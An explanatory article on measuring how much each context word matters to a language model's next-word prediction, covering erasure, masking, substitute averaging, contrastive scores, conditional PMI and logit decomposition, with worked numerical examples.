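# Change in next-word probability as a measure of how much each context word matters to a language model

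## What does it mean to measure a context word by the change in next-word probability?

The change in next-word probability measures how much an earlier word matters to a language model's prediction of the next word. To compute it, a researcher records the probability the model gives to the next word, removes one earlier word, and records the probability again. The more the probability falls, the more the prediction depended on the removed word. This measure is one of a family of procedures called attribution methods, which score each input word for its part in a model's output.

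### Predictions as probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model outputs a probability distribution, which gives each word in its vocabulary a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. In the textbook's example, the distribution after "So long and thanks for" gives "all" 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To generate text, a program picks a word from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the next distribution gives "the" 77%, "your" 17%, "our" 4% and "of" 2%.

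The context words are the words already in the model's input. The target word is the word whose probability we measure. It can be any word in the vocabulary, not just the most probable one.

Models read and predict tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia). Scoring a word therefore requires deciding which tokens make it up. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, split text into words at spaces and punctuation marks and remove each context word whole. For the target word, they use just the first token, because it is the only one that the model predicts from the preceding context alone.

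Most versions of the measure use logarithms of probabilities. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and halving a probability lowers its logarithm by one bit. A fall from 80% to 40% is one bit, and so is a fall from 0.2% to 0.1%. Plain subtraction would give 40 percentage points for the first and a tenth of a point for the second, although the target loses half its probability in both cases. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Oh and Schuler (2023) point out in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* that importance scores built on log probabilities can therefore be summed too, which extends the measure from one target token to any sequence of them.

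### The formula and a worked case

The general form of the measure, the log-probability drop, is a difference of two terms:

log₂ P(target | full context) − log₂ P(target | context without the word)

Each score applies to one context word and one target word. In the textbook's example, "the" has a probability of 77% when "all" ends the context and 33% without it. The log-probability drop of "all" for the target "the" is therefore log₂ 0.77 − log₂ 0.33, or about 1.22 bits. For the target "your", whose probability falls from 17% to 15% without "all", the drop is only 0.18 bits.

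A positive value means that the context word made the target more likely, a negative value means that it made the target less likely, and zero means that it left the target's probability unchanged. Because the probabilities in a distribution sum to one, a context word that makes some targets more likely must make others less likely. For the words that actually come next in real text, however, Oh and Schuler found negative values much less often than positive ones in a preliminary analysis. They saw no easily interpretable relation between the negative-scoring words and the target, and concentrated on the high scores.

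Jiang and colleagues give a case in which the word removed looks quite unimportant. They had Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, answer a question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The model was partway through writing out its reasoning and had reached the words "While they are not a". Its top prediction for the next word was "complete", at 14.4%. The researchers then deleted a single "and" that stood 17 words earlier, left everything else in place and ran the model again. The probability of "complete" fell to 8.5%. In bits:

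log₂ 0.144 − log₂ 0.085 ≈ 0.76

The second most likely word, "significant", had a probability of 12.1% both before and after the deletion, so the score of "and" for that target is zero. "Significant" still became the model's top prediction, because "complete" dropped below it. The 5.9 percentage points that "complete" lost went to other words in the vocabulary, so the score of "and" must be negative for at least some of them.

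A change in the top prediction doesn't show how large the drop in probability was, and the formula measures only the drop. "Complete" kept about 59% of its probability, but it lost first place because its lead was only 2.3 points. If the top word had started at 60% and the second at 12%, the same 0.76-bit drop would have lowered the top word to about 35%, still well ahead if the second word stayed at 12%.

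The measure also differs from surprisal, a much older quantity with a similar formula. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ of its probability given the context, so it is high when the model gives the word a low probability. In the example, "complete" has a surprisal of 2.80 bits with "and" in place and 3.56 bits without it, and the difference is the same 0.76. A drop in log-probability is therefore the rise in the target word's surprisal when a context word is removed, and it is credited to the removed word.

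Surprisal measures how predictable a word was, but not which earlier words made it predictable. In the textbook example, "all" has a surprisal of 1.18 bits, which is fixed by the context before it. Its score as a context word depends on the target: 1.22 bits for "the", 0.18 bits for "your", and a different value for every other target. Researchers use the word "importance" for both surprisal and context-word scores, which causes confusion. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work that rates the importance of each token in a model's written reasoning by the negative log of that token's own probability. The same paper reports the objection that scores of this type are often low for tokens near the end of a sentence. A word there may be easy to predict and still have a large effect on what follows, which surprisal would not capture.

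### Where the probabilities come from

The formula doesn't depend on how the model works inside, but several later versions of the measure do, as do the methods that compete with it. Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain step by step in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*.

The model converts each token into an input vector, a list of numbers. In the simplest design, this is the sum of a vector for the token's identity and a vector for its position in the text. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back, so each position carries a running sum of its input vector and all the layer outputs so far. This sum is usually called the residual stream.

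Two kinds of computation feed the running sum. The first, attention, is the only place where information passes from one position to another. An attention head compares a query vector q at the current position i with a key vector k at each position j up to and including i, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax converts any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The head then takes a third vector from each position, the value vector, multiplies it by that position's weight and adds up the results. Many people have taken these attention weights as a ready-made measure of which words matter. Each layer has several heads, each with its own weights.

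The second kind, the feedforward layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (one common choice sets every negative number to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The model normalises the vector before each attention or feedforward step. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result with learned numbers.

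After the last layer there is one more normalisation. The model then multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one column per vocabulary item, which yields a raw score for each item, its logit. Softmax turns the logits into the next-word distribution. If z_w is the logit of word w, then

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Because of that denominator, a context word can help a target in two ways, by raising the target's own logit or by lowering the logits of its rivals. Take a toy vocabulary of three words with logits 2, 1 and 0. The first word has a probability of 66.5%. Lower the second word's logit from 1 to 0 and the first rises to 78.7%, a gain of 0.24 bits, although its own logit has not moved. The log-probability drop counts both kinds of help and does not tell them apart.

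Nobody can look up how much one word contributed to a prediction, because by the final layer the vector at the last position blends contributions from the entire context. The nonlinear function and the division by the standard deviation both act on this blend, so the effect of one word's contribution depends on the others. Removing a word and comparing outputs avoids this problem because it requires only the final probabilities. Oh and Schuler instead kept each word's contribution separate throughout the network, which is harder but lets them subtract it from the logits without a second run.

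### From classifiers to language models

Scoring words by removing them became established in 2016, mostly on networks trained for tasks other than next-word prediction. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) introduced an omission score, which measures how far the network's vector for a sentence moves when one word is left out. The score did not use probabilities. To illustrate it, the paper showed captions with two images, the one the network retrieved for the full sentence and the one it retrieved after the top-scoring word was removed.

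Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) introduced probability as the measure in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased single entries of word vectors, units inside the network, or whole words, and recorded the change in the log probability of the correct label. In their word-level tests, three networks classified sentences from film reviews by sentiment. In the strongest network, a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions), "masterpiece" had the highest score, 104, followed by "sweetest" and "dreadful".

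Li and colleagues also used negative scores, which mark words that the classifier did better without. Erasing "bonehead" from "The smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" helped the network recognise the phrase as strong praise. Erasing "skip" similarly helped with a sentence that urged readers to skip work to see the film. When a classifier's correct answer is known, a negative score suggests a mistake. The low-scoring words that Oh and Schuler later saw in next-word prediction were harder to interpret.

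Li and colleagues calculated the 2016 score by dividing the change in log-probability by the original log-probability. Their printed formula has the sign reversed, since it could never exceed 1 and they report scores above 1. If the correct label falls from 99% to 90%, its surprisal rises from 0.0145 to 0.152 bits, a relative increase of about 9.5. If it falls from 50% to 25%, surprisal rises from one bit to two, a relative increase of 1. Subtraction without division reverses the order, giving 0.14 bits for the first case and 1 bit for the second. The relative version inflates scores wherever the model was already nearly certain, and later formulas for language models dropped the division.

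A sentiment classifier picks one of a handful of labels for each sentence, whereas a language model predicts a token at every position from tens of thousands of options, and the natural target is the word that comes next in the text. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, deleted words from the context of an LSTM language model and measured the average rise in the negative log probability of the true next word. When they dropped all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five tokens back, perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log probability) rose by about 65%. Dropping the same number of tokens at random raised it by 17%. These increases equal roughly 0.72 and 0.23 bits per target word, which is the quantity in the formula above, but for many words removed at once and averaged over a corpus.

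Later work scored single words for single predictions. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted erasure and other attribution methods to explain why a language model predicted one next word rather than another. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) defines the basic erasure score as the model's output for a word given the entire input, minus its output for that word with a chosen token removed, and credits the approach to Li and colleagues.

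The definition has changed little since. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, describe context attribution as the question of how removing parts of a prompt changes a model's output. The direct method, leave-one-out, removes one piece at a time and reruns the model, which takes n runs for a prompt of n tokens. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also score a prompt token by the log of a ratio, the probability of the model's response with the token over its probability without it. They calculate the probability without the token by averaging over every token that could have stood in its place, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt. Because this doesn't shorten the prompt, a word can score differently than it would if it were deleted.

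## How is a word removed, and which change in the output is measured?

The log-probability drop compares the target word's probability given the full context with its probability when one context word is removed. The model computes the first probability directly. For the second, a researcher has to decide what input to give the model instead, and different choices give different scores. The researcher also has to decide which change in the output to measure.

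### What each removal leaves behind

The simplest method is to delete the word, which shifts every later word toward the start. Jiang and colleagues point out that this mixes the effect of losing the word with that of changing the position information. They still delete words to find the influential ones, but they leave the text intact when they later suppress one.

The shorter text may also be ungrammatical, which can systematically distort the scores. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative, so that the scores reflect its response to bad grammar. Deleting a word from "It's a masterpiece" changes the label to negative whatever the word means. Many words in a positive review therefore look important, while none in a negative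 review do, because its label stays negative after any deletion.

Deleting a word can make the text ungrammatical, and in next-word prediction it can also change which word should come next. Take a sentence from Yin and Neubig, "Can you stop the dog from", with "barking" as the target. Without "dog", the text ends in "stop the from", which is ungrammatical. Without "from", it reads "Can you stop the dog", which is fine, but the natural next word is now "from". "Barking" loses most of its probability, even though it would still fit one word later. This can happen whenever the deleted word comes right before the target.

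To keep the positions fixed, researchers replace the word with a mask token, a token for unknown words, a padding token or a vector of zeros. This works only if the model has learned to treat the replacement as missing information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of training BERT, a model that learned language by filling in masked words, to classify single words by sentiment, and then scoring each word by replacing it with the mask token. Every score depends on the classifier's output for a lone mask, which never occurred in the sentiment data. That output depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings.

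Earlier critics objected that nobody can tell whether a drop comes from lost information or from unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues reject this objection for a single trained model, because replacing the word clearly caused the prediction to change. They object instead that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, when on out-of-distribution input it partly reflects accidents of training. They propose training the classifier on texts with most of the words removed as well as on whole texts, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. This works, but the scores then explain the retrained model rather than the original one.

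Removing a word is harder in ordinary left-to-right language models than in BERT, because they have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that these models also never learned to treat zero vectors or padding as an absence of information. The paper's own model is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens at every position, so its mask does represent missing information.

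Recent work differs on the best filler. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces a removed token's input vector with that of the end-of-sequence token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) avoids tokens that mark the beginning or end of a sequence, because they can act as attention sinks, positions that attract large attention weights regardless of the text. It uses zero vectors and then repeats its tests with padding tokens, although the Qwen models' padding token is also their end-of-sequence token. On the LLaMA and Qwen models, changing the filler did not affect how the paper's attribution method ranked against the alternatives. This supports comparisons between methods, but it is weaker evidence about individual words, whose scores can change considerably while an average over many passages stays the same.

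A researcher can also leave the word in the text and block the other positions from attending to it. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over this method, deletion and replacement with a mask token, so that they don't depend on any single method.

A word can be hidden in more than one way, and the choice affects how attention is redistributed. Suppose an attention head's comparison scores for three positions are 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the researcher excludes the top position before softmax, the other two share all the weight, 73% and 27%. Jiang and colleagues instead set the word's key and value vectors to zero. This changes its score from 2 to 0 and the weights to 21%, 58% and 21%, so the removed position keeps a fifth of the attention but adds nothing to the head's output.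 They also do this after the model has read the prompt, so the method removes only the word's direct contribution and leaves whatever later words had already absorbed from it.

Jiang and colleagues tried detecting influential words by deleting each word and by zeroing its keys and values, and both methods led to the same choice of word to suppress on over 90% of questions. That choice also depended on a separate check in which the model judged whether each word was needed, so the raw rankings may have agreed less well. Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on text classifiers and found that some leave inputs further out of distribution than others.

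### Averaging over plausible substitutes

Instead of a blank, a researcher can try many ordinary words in the gap and average the predictions. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, did this for classifiers. With v for a substitute, the target's probability without the word becomes

P(target | context without the word) = Σ_v P(v | rest of context) × P(target | context with v in the gap)

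BERT estimates how likely each substitute is, and the classifier gives a prediction for each completed sentence. The classifier has to run once per substitute, and BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues leave out substitutes with a likelihood of one in 100,000 or less. *Double Trouble* (2021) keeps only the ten most likely. On a deletion test where lower is better, the ten-substitute version scored 0.473 and the version with the longer list scored 0.478. The two versions' word scores had a correlation of 0.72, so using only ten substitutes does not worsen the average result but can still change the scores within a sentence.

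Kim and colleagues average over replacement words drawn from BERT because a strange replacement can make an unimportant word look important. In one of their examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 89.0%, while replacing it with the word "a" lowers it only to 97.7%. Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had marked as neutral received an average score of 0.175 with zero vectors and 0.053 with averaging. Kim and colleagues also report that their method did better on a test that replaces the top-scoring words one after another, but this test also draws its replacements from BERT, which probably favours their method.

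Harbecke and Alt's method, OLM (for occlusion and language modelling), uses the same formula with substitutes sampled from BERT. They applied it to a film review, "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a classifier correctly labelled negative. The 100 substitutes for "forced" included "cold" and "old", and the classifier remained certain that the review was negative with either word. With "warm", "nice" or "beautiful", the probability of a negative label fell below 0.1%. OLM therefore gave "forced" a high score, while deletion, the unknown token and three gradient-based methods gave it low scores.

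I would not call either result wrong.

Deletion shows that the review stays negative without "forced", since "condescending" is negative enough by itself. OLM shows that many other words in that position would have turned the review positive. The two methods measure different things, and their scores often differ. Harbecke and Alt found that OLM's scores had a correlation with deletion's of 0.60 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 on sentiment and only 0.25 on judging grammaticality. They also acknowledge that BERT sometimes proposes words that are ungrammatical or make no sense for the task, which is a weakness of OLM.

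A language model can weigh the substitutes without BERT's help. Shilpika and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the model's own next-token probabilities:

P(v | before, after) ∝ P(v | before) × P(after | before, v)

Here "before" and "after" are the parts of the prompt on either side of the gap. A left-to-right model can compute both factors on the right-hand side.

Averaging over substitutes limits how high a context word can score. Let p be the target's probability with the full context, and q the probability of the actual context word given the rest of the context. The actual word is one of the substitutes, so it adds q × p to the sum, and no other term is negative. The averaged probability is therefore at least q × p, and the log-probability drop can't exceed −log₂ q. If the rest of the context gives a word a probability of 80%, its score can't exceed 0.32 bits, even if deleting it would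 make the target far less probable. The results of Shilpika and colleagues fit this limit. Across eight small models, tokens with scores near zero mostly appeared where the rest of the prompt left few alternatives, except in the older GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

### Probability, log probability and log odds

Once the removal method is settled, there are three common ways to express the target's loss. Let p be its probability with the full context and p′ its probability after the removal:

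- drop in probability: p − p′
- drop in log probability: log₂ p − log₂ p′
- drop in log odds: log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(p′ / (1 − p′))

OLM uses plain probability, Kim and colleagues use log odds, and most work on language models uses log probability. For a single target word, all three scores rank the context words in the same order. The target's probability with the full context, p, is the same for every context word, and each score rises as p′, the probability after a context word is removed, falls.

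The rankings can differ once a researcher pools scores across several targets. In this invented case, two context words, A and B, each affect one of two targets:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Mean drop in probability | Mean drop in log probability | Mean drop in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 0.90 | 0.010 | | | |
| Without A | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.29 bits | 1.29 bits |
| Without B | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 0.004 | 1.00 bits | 1.01 bits |

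B ranks first by log probability because its target loses a larger share of its probability, while A ranks first by the other two measures. For rare targets, the change in log odds is almost the same as the change in log probability, but log odds magnify changes close to certainty. Replacing the comma in "clearly, great fun" with padding lowered the classifier's log probability by 0.14 bits, but its log odds by 2.5 bits.

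### Whole responses and whole distributions

Log probabilities add up along a text, so the drop for a whole response is the sum of the drops for its tokens. *DeltaTrace* uses such a sum for any chosen span of a response, and keeps the preceding response tokens the same with and without the removed words. Because those tokens are fixed, most of the drop can fall on a single token. If someone removes "France" from a question about its capital, the first token of "Paris" may become much less likely, but the rest of the name is still easy to predict once that token is in place. A per-token average over a long response can then make the drop look small.

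Sums also let gains and losses cancel. Removing a word might lower one response token's log probability by one bit and raise another's by one bit, for a total of zero. Jiang and colleagues average the change over the response and then take the absolute value, so a word that made the response less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely. They examine only words whose removal shifts the average by at least 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) per token.

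Knowing whether a score is positive or negative can help improve a prompt. Shilpika and colleagues gave a small Llama model a prompt that began with the label "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The second token of "Passage" had a negative score, which with averaging means that typical substitutes would have made the response more likely. The model favoured a token that completes the word "Sentence". When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent reply with the year, 1997, instead of its earlier muddled one.

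All these scores concern a chosen target. A researcher who wants to know whether a word affected the prediction at all can compare the entire next-word distributions. Let P be the distribution with the full context, Q the one after the removal, and M the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Jiang and colleagues use for single predictions, is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_w P(w) log₂(P(w) / M(w)) + ½ Σ_w Q(w) log₂(Q(w) / M(w))

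The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from zero, when the two distributions are identical, to one bit, when no word has nonzero probability in both. The related Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q (the distribution after the word is removed) from P (the distribution with the full context) is the average drop in log-probability over all possible next words, weighted by each word's probability under P.

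Divergence and the drop in the target's log-probability can rank context words in opposite orders for the same target, because divergence also counts changes in the probabilities of other words. Suppose the model gives the target 10%, a rival 80% and everything else 10%. Removing word A halves the target to 5% and leaves the rival at 80%. Removing word B lowers the target only to 9% but lowers the rival to 10%. The log-probability drop is 1 bit for A and 0.15 bits for B, while the divergence, with "everything else" counted as a single word, is 0.01 bits for A and 0.45 bits for B.

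To address this problem, Jiang and colleagues call a context word a pivot word only if removing it changes the model's top prediction and if the word the model actually wrote was the top prediction either before or after the removal. The second condition relates the measure to the target word, but the result is only yes or no, and it depends on how close the second most likely word was to the top prediction.

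### Contrastive scores

A model has to get many things right at once to predict "barking": that a verb comes next, that it ends in "-ing", and that it is something dogs do. The plain drop lumps the evidence for all of these together. Yin and Neubig argue that this makes it a poor explanation, because the word just before the target often settles the grammar and takes most of the credit. Their alternative is to explain why the model preferred the target to a particular other word, the foil. With s for the model's output for a word, such as its logit, the contrastive erasure score of a context word is

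[s(target | full) − s(target | without)] − [s(foil | full) − s(foil | without)]

If s is the log probability, this equals the change in log₂(P(target) / P(foil)), the log odds of the target against the foil. Logits give the same result apart from the unit, because the softmax denominator is the same for both words and cancels.

In an invented example, a model given "Can you stop the dog from" assigns a probability of 0.40 to "barking" as the next word and 0.10 to "crying". Removing "from" lowers these probabilities to 0.02 and 0.005. Removing "dog" instead lowers "barking" to 0.10 and leaves "crying" at 0.10.

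| Score | "from" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in probability of "barking" | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Drop in log probability of "barking" | 4.3 bits | 2 bits |
| Contrastive score, log odds | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Contrastive score, plain probability | 0.285 | 0.300 |

"From" has the largest effect on the probability of "barking", but it raises the probability of "crying" by the same factor of 20, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. "Dog" accounts for the whole preference for "barking". The last row shows that the choice of scale affects contrastive scores, even with a single target. With plain probabilities, "dog" scores only slightly higher than "from", because removing "from" lowers "barking" by more percentage points than "crying", even though both fall by a factor of 20.

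Yin and Neubig replace a word's vector with zeros instead of deleting the word. They also built contrastive versions of two gradient-based scores, and tested all three methods on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). Both models are now old and small, but these tests are still the fullest account of what contrastive scoring adds.

The first test used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, one grammatical and one not, that differ in one word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", replacing "themselves" with "herself" breaks the agreement with "teenagers". The grammatical word was the target and the ungrammatical one the foil. Simple rules marked the context word that decides between them, here "teenagers". The test covered five grammatical phenomena in eleven sets of sentences (the paper's text gives twelve, but its results list eleven). A good score should rank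 the marked word near the top. The main metric, mean reciprocal rank, is the average over sentences of 1 divided by the marked word's rank, so a sentence where it ranks second contributes ½.

Averaged over the eleven sets, plain erasure scored 0.60 on GPT-2, barely above the 0.57 of a random ranking, while contrastive erasure scored 0.65. On GPT-Neo, plain erasure scored 0.61, random 0.57 and contrastive 0.73. The contrast helped in nine of the eleven sets on each model, but on GPT-2 contrastive erasure still did worse than random on four sets. In two of these, the deciding word, such as "this" or "those", came directly before the target, so a plain score's tendency to favor the last word gave the right answer. With an adjective in between, contrastive erasure was ahead again, at 0.68 against 0.58. For most of the methods tested, the gain from the contrast grew with the distance between the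 deciding word and the target.

The scoring rules may also be unreliable. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* repeats the test but drops two of the subject-verb sets because many of their sentences start with a word like "many" or "most", which reveals the number of the subject just as well as the noun does. The test would unfairly penalize a model that relies on "many". In the remaining sets, contrastive erasure aligned less well with the grammatical evidence than a method that traces each word's contribution to the logits inside the model.

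Yin and Neubig then tested whether the scores help people. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two candidate next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. Each student worked through ten word pairs with 40 sentences per pair, which gave 4,000 answers. For each pair, the student saw either no explanation or words highlighted by one of four methods. GPT-2 gave the real next word the higher probability in exactly half the sentences, so always picking the real next word would do no better than guessing at random.

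| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 63.9% |

The gain in accuracy was small, at 1.5 percentage points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs. Its p-value was 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance. The effect on perceived usefulness was clearer, at 6.3 points. Most of the students' success came from sentences where GPT-2 was right. Where it was wrong, their accuracy was close to chance in every condition, including 47% with plain erasure and 52% with contrastive erasure. The students also saw explanations of the same choice they had to guess, which could in principle reveal the answer, although Yin and Neubig consider this hard to do with highlighted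 words alone.

Finally, they asked which foils the model rules out using the same context words. For each of several frequent target words, they took 10,000 foils, computed contrastive scores over 500 sentences, and grouped the foils with similar scores. They used gradient-based scores because erasure would have taken too many runs. Female pronouns of all kinds fell into one group when the target was "he", and plural nouns did when the target was a singular noun. GPT-2 relied on names and other gendered words in the context to choose a pronoun of the right gender. When it chose wrongly, it was often because of a name or pronoun of the opposite gender.

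### When the drop equals conditional PMI

The log-probability drop has the same form as a much older statistic. The pointwise mutual information of two words x and y is log(P(x | y) / P(x)), which measures how much more likely x becomes once y is known. If everything else in the context is known as well, it becomes conditional PMI:

log₂ P(target | word, rest of context) − log₂ P(target | rest of context)

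*Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) uses BERT and similar models to estimate the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between two words in a sentence. For "That theory is realistic", Hoover and colleagues mask "realistic" and record its probability, then mask "theory" as well and record the probability of "realistic" again. The score is the log of the first probability divided by the second. True PMI is symmetric, so the score should be the same if the two words swap roles. BERT's training doesn't enforce this, so they add the scores from both directions to get one score per pair.

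The difficult term is P(target | rest of context), the target's probability when the word in the gap is unknown. The laws of probability allow only one way to compute it from the model's predictions, which is to average them over everything that could fill the gap, weighted by how likely each filler is given the rest. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves this for classifiers. A fixed filler such as a zero vector satisfies the same laws only for an imaginary language in which every position always holds that filler. The same paper shows that if the averaging is correct and the model's predictions are perfect, log-probability scores equal the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the real data. If the averaging is correct but the model is imperfect, the scores equal the PMI of the language as the model represents it. The Bayes' rule method of Shilpika and colleagues computes this second quantity,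 which is symmetric because all its terms come from one joint distribution.

Deletion leaves no word in that position, whereas conditional PMI treats the word as unknown and averages over the words that could fill the gap. The two measures may be close for an optional word, such as "big" in "the big dog", because the shorter text is ordinary English and the target still comes next. For "from" they can be far apart. In the invented example, "barking" has a 40% probability with "from" in place, and deleting "from" lowers its log probability by 4.3 bits. Suppose the model gives "from" a 75% probability after "Can you stop the dog". Averaging over the gap then gives "barking" a probability of at least 0.75 × 0.40, or 30%, so the conditional PMI of "from" is at most 0.42 bits.

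## How can a word's contribution be subtracted without running the model again?

Oh and Schuler keep each context word's contribution separate as it passes through the network, so the final logits are a sum with one term per context word. A researcher can then remove a word by subtracting its term, and ΔLP is the resulting drop in the next word's log-probability. Deletion, masking and averaging over substitutes instead require changing the input and running the model at least once more for each context word.

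### Following each word through the layers

Oh and Schuler split the residual stream, the running sum at each position, into one part for each token up to that position, plus a bias part that belongs to no token:

vector at position i = Σ_k (part from token k) + bias part

Before the first layer, the vector at position 3 comes entirely from token 3, so the parts for tokens 1 and 2 and the bias part are all zero. Every later operation has to act on each part separately, and the results must still add up to the vector the model computes.

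In normalisation, the method can subtract each part's mean from that part, because the means of the parts add up to the mean of the whole vector. Standard deviations don't add up this way, so the method divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector, as the model does. It then applies the learned rescaling to every part and adds the learned shift to the bias part.

Attention is easier, because a head only multiplies vectors by a matrix and adds them up with weights, and both steps can be done separately for each token's part. The weights are the ones the model calculated for the full context. Suppose an earlier layer has moved some information from token 2 into position 4, and a head at position 5 gives position 4 a weight of 30%. The head takes token 2's part at position 4, multiplies it by its matrix, and adds 30% of the result to token 2's part at position 5. The information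 is therefore still credited to token 2, even though it arrived through another word's position.

The feedforward layer is harder, because it applies a nonlinear function f to each of its units (neurons), and f of a sum is generally not the sum of the f's. Oh and Schuler replace the curve with its tangent line at the value z that the neuron reached:

f(z) = s·z + c, with slope s = f′(z) and intercept c = f(z) − f′(z)·z

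The line and the curve meet at that value, so the replacement leaves the neuron's output unchanged. Because a line can be applied to each part separately, the method multiplies each part by the slope and adds the intercept to the bias part. This works for any function with a tangent at the value reached. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, has a tangent everywhere except at zero.

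After the last layer, the final normalisation and the output matrix turn each part into a list of logits, one for every vocabulary item. The model's logits z are the sum of these lists:

z = Σ_k z_k + b

Here z_k is the contribution of token k, and b is what has become of the bias part.

### Subtracting one word's logits

To score token k, Oh and Schuler subtract z_k from the logits and apply softmax again:

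ΔLP = log₂ softmax(z)[target] − log₂ softmax(z − z_k)[target]

An invented case with two context words and a vocabulary of three shows what the second softmax does.

| | Target | Rival | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from word A | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Logits from word B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bias | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The full logits give the target a probability of 66.5%. Without A, the logits are 0.5, 0.8 and 0, and the probability falls to 33.8%, so ΔLP is 0.98 bits. Without B, the logits are 1.7, 0.4 and 0, and the probability rises to 68.7%, so ΔLP is −0.05 bits. B added 0.3 to the target's logit but 0.6 to the rival's. Ranking words by the target's logit alone would count B as helpful.

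The logit contributions add up exactly, but the ΔLP scores do not. Subtracting both words leaves only the bias, which gives the target a probability of 35.5%. This is a drop of 0.91 bits, while the two separate scores sum to 0.93. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the same limit for methods that split a prediction by layer instead of by word. Their contributions add up in logits, but not after softmax converts the logits to probabilities.

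A single run gives ΔLP for every pair of context word and target word in a passage, but each layer must process about n²/2 vectors for n tokens instead of n. At 2,048 tokens, the longest input the OPT models accept, that means about 2.1 million vectors instead of 2,048. Leave-one-out requires a similar amount of computation. Removing a token changes only the positions after it, so n reruns also recompute about n²/2 positions. The single-run method therefore needs fewer runs but not obviously less arithmetic. Oh and Schuler list the extra computation among their method's limitations, since standard software is highly optimised for ordinary matrix multiplication and not for the decomposed form.

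Related methods require much less computation if one logit is enough. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that one forward pass and one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients) can split a chosen logit among all the input tokens, provided that the software treats certain values as constants. The same two passes can split the difference between two logits, which is enough for a contrastive score. It is not enough for ΔLP, because the softmax denominator depends on what each word added to every logit in the vocabulary.

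### Words of several tokens and the bias term

If the target word has several tokens, Oh and Schuler calculate the context word's ΔLP for each one in turn, with the target's earlier tokens already in the context, and add up the results. If the context word has several tokens, they subtract the logits of all its tokens together and apply softmax once.

Subtracting several tokens together can give a much larger score than adding their separate scores. Suppose a name consists of two tokens, each of which adds 3 to the target's logit, and the only other vocabulary item has a logit of zero. The target's probability starts at 99.8%. Subtracting either token lowers it to 95.3%, a drop of 0.07 bits in log probability. Subtracting both lowers it to 50%, a drop of 1 bit. Adding the two separate scores would give the name 0.13 bits, about an eighth of its joint effect.

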